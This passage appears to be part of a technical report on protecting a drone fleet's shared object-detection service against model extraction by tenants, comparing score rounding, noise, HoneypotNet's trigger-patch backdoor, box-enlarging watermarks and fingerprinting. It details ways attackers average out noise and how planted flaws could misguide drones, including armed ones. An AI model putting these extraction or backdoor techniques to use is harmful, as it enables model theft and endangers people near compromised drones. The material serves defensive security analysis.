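A tenant who copies the detector during ordinary missions is hard to notice, so the operator might alter the detector's answers instead. Some changes make the answers less useful for training a copy, while others leave a watermark in any model trained on them. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, treats making copying harder and proving afterwards that it happened as separate aims. *THEMIS* (2025) likewise describes watermarks as a way to verify ownership rather than prevent theft.

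Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a test of altered scores or planted flaws on an object detector, even in 2025 or 2026. Koda and Morikawa's ownership mark seems to be the only one tested on copied detectors.

### Rounding scores and adding noise

Rounding the scores is the mildest change, and honest tenants would lose very little by it. For example, the service would return 0.5 for vehicles scored at 0.54 and 0.46.

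Rounding the scores can't protect the model more than removing them, and how much removing them helps depends on the attacker's pictures. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) used general photographs to copy watermarked classifiers of 200 bird species. The copies were about 74% accurate when trained on full probabilities, but only about 50% when trained on labels alone. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker pictures from the same collection as the target's training data, and the copy reached 60.5% with or without scores. A dishonest tenant's pictures would match the training data similarly well.

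Caliber itself adds noise. For each class k, the model computes a raw score z_k, and the service returns

z_k + ε_k

where ε_k is a random number with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The operator measures the typical gap between the two highest scores, then fits a curve showing how accuracy falls as the noise grows relative to that gap. The curve gives the noise needed for any chosen loss of accuracy. A little noise changes only the scores, but more noise also changes which class comes first.

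Wang and colleagues tested this on a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The attacker had 25,000 pictures to query it with and trained copies of three designs.

| Share of its accuracy the service keeps | Service's accuracy | Copies' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7–61.0% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8–60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2–56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3–51.5% |

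At the strongest setting, the service lost 16.8 percentage points of accuracy and the copies lost 8.6 to 10.8. This left the copies more accurate than the service, because training on many noisy answers averages out some of the errors. The defence worked better with a language model that answered multiple-choice questions. When noise cut its accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%, two of the three smaller models trained on its answers did not improve.

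Wang and colleagues would add noise to answers only for accounts that monitoring has flagged. *T2S* (2026) points out that defences of this kind usually depend on spotting malicious queries, which is hard in practice. If monitoring flags an honest tenant because fog makes its pictures look unfamiliar, the noise makes that tenant's detector less accurate just when flying is most difficult. Wang and colleagues say that providers should not use Caliber in safety-critical deployments.

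### Why drone video weakens the noise

An attacker can average out random noise by submitting the same picture several times. The average of M answers has a noise variance of σ²/M, where σ² is the noise variance of a single answer. In the Caliber tests, a copy trained on one answer per picture was 50.0% accurate. Accuracy rose to 56.9% with four answers per picture and 60.4% with 16, almost the same as with no defence.

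The service can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same picture. With this defense, sixteen repeats left the copy at 50.3%. But a slightly different picture gets new noise, and a hovering drone constantly produces slightly different pictures. At one frame every two seconds, a drone collects 16 in 32 seconds. A tenant's 40 drones could collect 16 views of each of 10,000 scenes in about 2.2 hours, not counting the time to fly between scenes. That is 160,000 queries, fewer than the tenant sends on an ordinary day.

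Colluding tenants have an easier way around altered answers. If the operator has flagged only one of them, the other can submit the same picture and get the unaltered answer. Comparing the two answers also reveals which of them the operator suspects.

In the discussion section of *MEAOD*, Li and colleagues suggest that detectors randomly give some confident detections a low score, so that the attacker discards them. They add that this may also affect ordinary users, but they did not measure the effect on either the attacker or users.

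Suppose a fleet is searching for a missing person and the service hides 10% of confident detections at random. If the person appears in five frames and the service decides separately each time, the chance of hiding all five detections is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The search is fairly safe, but an attacker can easily fill in a missing box from the neighbouring frames. If the service instead hides the same object in every frame, the attacker can't recover the box, but there is a 10% chance that the searchers never see the person.

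Legitimate drones may also have to act before five frames arrive, whereas someone training a copy can compare saved answers for weeks. Caliber's noise takes almost no time to add, but Zhao and colleagues note that defences that compute an answer designed to mislead may need more computing power. On a busy edge server, the extra work could make some requests miss their deadline.

### Planting a flaw in the copy

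Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, let the attacker train a copy but try to make it fail on command. They replace a classifier's last layer with a "honeypot layer" and train that layer by repeating three steps:

1. Train a small stand-in model on the honeypot layer's answers, as an attacker would.
2. Search for a patch of pixels that makes the stand-in choose one particular class, whatever the picture shows.
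3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it gives the original answers to ordinary pictures but chooses that class when the patch is present.

In the third step, training minimises

ℓ(H(x), F(x)) + ℓ(H(x + δ), y)

where F is the original classifier, H is the version with the honeypot layer, δ is the patch and y is the chosen class. The attacker never receives a picture with the patch. The copy becomes vulnerable to it by learning from slightly altered probabilities for ordinary pictures.

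The researchers protected four image classifiers and ran five extraction attacks against each, with 30,000 queries per attack. The patch made the copies choose the intended class 57% to 92% of the time. The copies were at most 4.7 percentage points less accurate than copies of unprotected classifiers, and the researchers state in their own comparison of defences that HoneypotNet doesn't hinder extraction. They report that the protected service keeps its original performance, but show this only in a graph for one of the four classifiers.

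This defence has a serious drawback for a fleet, because it deliberately gives all five tenants a weakness in order to punish a thief. The honeypot layer that honest tenants use is trained to respond to the patch, so someone who learned the patch, or found a similar one by experimenting on a copy, might be able to fool the original service.

The flaw could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft. If a copy guides a delivery drone, a misread obstacle could injure someone below, and the drone's operator may not know that its supplier stole the model. Even if the owner never uses the patch, someone else could discover it. A civilian operator would probably struggle to justify that risk when a harmless mark would also help to prove ownership.

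An army might welcome a flaw that hid its vehicles from an enemy's copied detector. But an armed drone that chooses between targets, as Scaleout's did, may attack a different target if it fails to detect one. The army would also have to put a physical patch on its vehicles, whereas the HoneypotNet experiments added the patch directly to image files.

### Marking a detector's boxes

Koda and Morikawa mark a copied detector by making some boxes slightly too large. The owner groups objects in the training pictures by appearance and chooses one compact group. In one test, the group consisted mainly of small cars. Whenever the service detects an object in this group, it enlarges the box's width and height by a fixed percentage. A copy trained on these answers learns to draw oversized boxes around the same kind of object.

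To check a suspect model, the owner sends it pictures and compares its boxes with the original detector's. For each object that both models find, the owner calculates

r = (w_g × h_g) / (w_f × h_f)

where w_g and h_g are the width and height of the suspect's box, and w_f and h_f are those of the original's unaltered box. The owner then divides the average r for the marked kind of object by the average r for everything else. An independent model should score about 1. A copy that had fully learned a 5% enlargement would score about 1.1, since 1.05² ≈ 1.10.

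The researchers trained 30 copies and 30 independent models for each setting. They measured how well the score separated the two groups, where 100% means every copy scored higher than every independent model and 50% is no better than guessing. They also tested an attacker who could find and correct 80% of the enlarged boxes. The table shows results with boxes enlarged by 20%.

| Target's pictures | Share of objects marked | Separation without a mark | With the mark | After the attacker's corrections |
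|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 3% | 30.6% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Traffic signs and lights | 3% | 38.1% | 100% | 62.4% |
| Pedestrians in cities | 5% | 87.1% | 99.9% | 87.1% |

A much weaker mark, enlarging 2% of objects by 5%, also perfectly separated copies from independent models on the everyday photographs. The checks needed only 279 pictures. But 30 independent models are too few to rule out false accusations. If 10% of independent models looked like copies, a sample of 30 would include none of them about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

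The mark does nothing to prevent copying. Copies of the everyday-photograph detector had an mAP@50 of about 67.4 with or without it. Koda and Morikawa argue that honest users still get a box that surrounds the object, but they did not measure how much the larger box harms those users. mAP@50 could easily miss that harm, because a box 20% wider and taller than the true one has an overlap of 1/1.44, or about 0.69, which is above the 0.5 needed to count as correct.

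That error hardly matters for counting cars, but a drone that judges distance from apparent size would place an object 30 metres away at 25 metres. The box might also change size suddenly if the service recognised a car as the marked kind in one frame but not the next, which could confuse tracking software. The operator should probably exclude from marking any kind of object that drones use for navigation. The service also has to crop each object and run a second network on the crop before replying, which takes time when a frame contains dozens of objects.

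Tenants can't expose the mark by comparing answers if they all receive the same enlarged boxes, but the owner then can't use the mark to identify which tenant made a copy. Giving each tenant a different mark would solve this, but two tenants could expose the marking by submitting the same picture and comparing the boxes. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) gives each of 1,000 distributed copies of a model its own signature so that the owner can trace a leak. That would suit a fleet with onboard models, where the thief takes the weights.

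### Whether marks and fingerprints survive

Li and colleagues argue, without testing it, that watermarks and fingerprints would not stop MEAOD, because its copies learn from real pictures in the ordinary way and don't pick up enough detail about how the target separates one class from another. Koda and Morikawa's results count against this as a general rule, because their copies also learned from real pictures and still inherited the mark. But nobody seems to have tested the box mark against MEAOD, and MEAOD's label corrections might remove some of the mark.

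Ownership marks on classifiers often fail against an attacker who expects them. Xu and colleagues compared five marks, including their own, Neural Honeytrace. It shifts the target model's answers towards a chosen class when a picture resembles those in a secret set. The table shows how often each mark appeared in copies of the bird classifier after an ordinary attack and after one in which the attacker averaged the answers to several altered versions of each picture. The last column gives the number of queries needed to prove ownership after the most damaging attack in the study.

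| Mark | Ordinary attack | Averaged answers | Queries for proof, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 45.5% | 0.2% | 6,710,128 |
| EWE | 50.4% | 1.6% | 150,978 |
| Composite | 67.6% | 0% | No proof possible |
| MEA-Defender | 69.4% | 4.0% | 24,156 |
| Neural Honeytrace | 52.8% | 34.2% | 590 |

The paper's formula gives about twice as many queries as the last column, but the ranking stays the same. DAWN would be a poor choice for drones in any case, because it deliberately returns wrong labels for some queries.

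Neural Honeytrace also made the copies less accurate. After an ordinary attack, they were 42.6% accurate, compared with about 74% for copies carrying the other marks. The protected classifier was 80.1% accurate, about two points below most of the others. The drop in the copies' accuracy may disappear when the attacker has well-matched pictures. In a test on a ten-class classifier with 91.4% accuracy, an attacker who used the target's own training pictures made a copy that was 89.4% accurate, and the mark appeared only 29.2% of the time.

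Fingerprinting requires no change to the service, so it doesn't affect honest users. The owner looks for inputs to which the model gives distinctive answers, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same ones. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes the open problem of finding inputs that still identify a copy after a thief modifies it, but don't falsely identify independently trained models as copies. This may be especially difficult for drone detectors, because many start from the same public weights and could make the same odd mistakes.

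### What proof is worth against different holders

Proof of copying is most useful against a competitor subject to the same law as the owner. The owner can buy the competitor's service, test it for the mark, and perhaps ask a court to order access to the weights. If the gateway's log shows that the competitor was once a tenant and received the marked answers, that supports the evidence from the test. If the contract forbade training on the answers, the owner could also sue for breach instead of relying only on trade-secret law.

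The owner should deposit the secret test pictures and the expected results with an independent party before using the mark. Otherwise the competitor could claim that the owner searched for a coincidence afterwards, or could produce a mark of its own. *ComMark* (2025) warns that existing marks are vulnerable to forgery, scaling and JPEG compression. A competitor's service might scale and compress every picture it receives without intending to hide a theft.

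A foreign firm may be outside the jurisdiction of the owner's courts, or may refuse to sell the owner an account. The owner could still use proof of copying to persuade customers to avoid the firm or a government to restrict its imports. A test that outsiders can repeat would be more convincing than the unpublished account data behind some of the accusations against Moonshot. But once the test pictures are public, the firm can train its model to answer them normally, so the owner may get only one good chance to use them.

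Proof of ownership has almost no legal value against an opposing military and is unlikely to deter it. To test for the mark, the owner would also need a captured drone whose detector still runs and shows its bounding boxes. A successful test would still be useful intelligence, because it would show that the model had leaked and that the enemy's drones probably share some of its blind spots. The owner would then know to replace the model and could study which vehicles the copy fails to detect.
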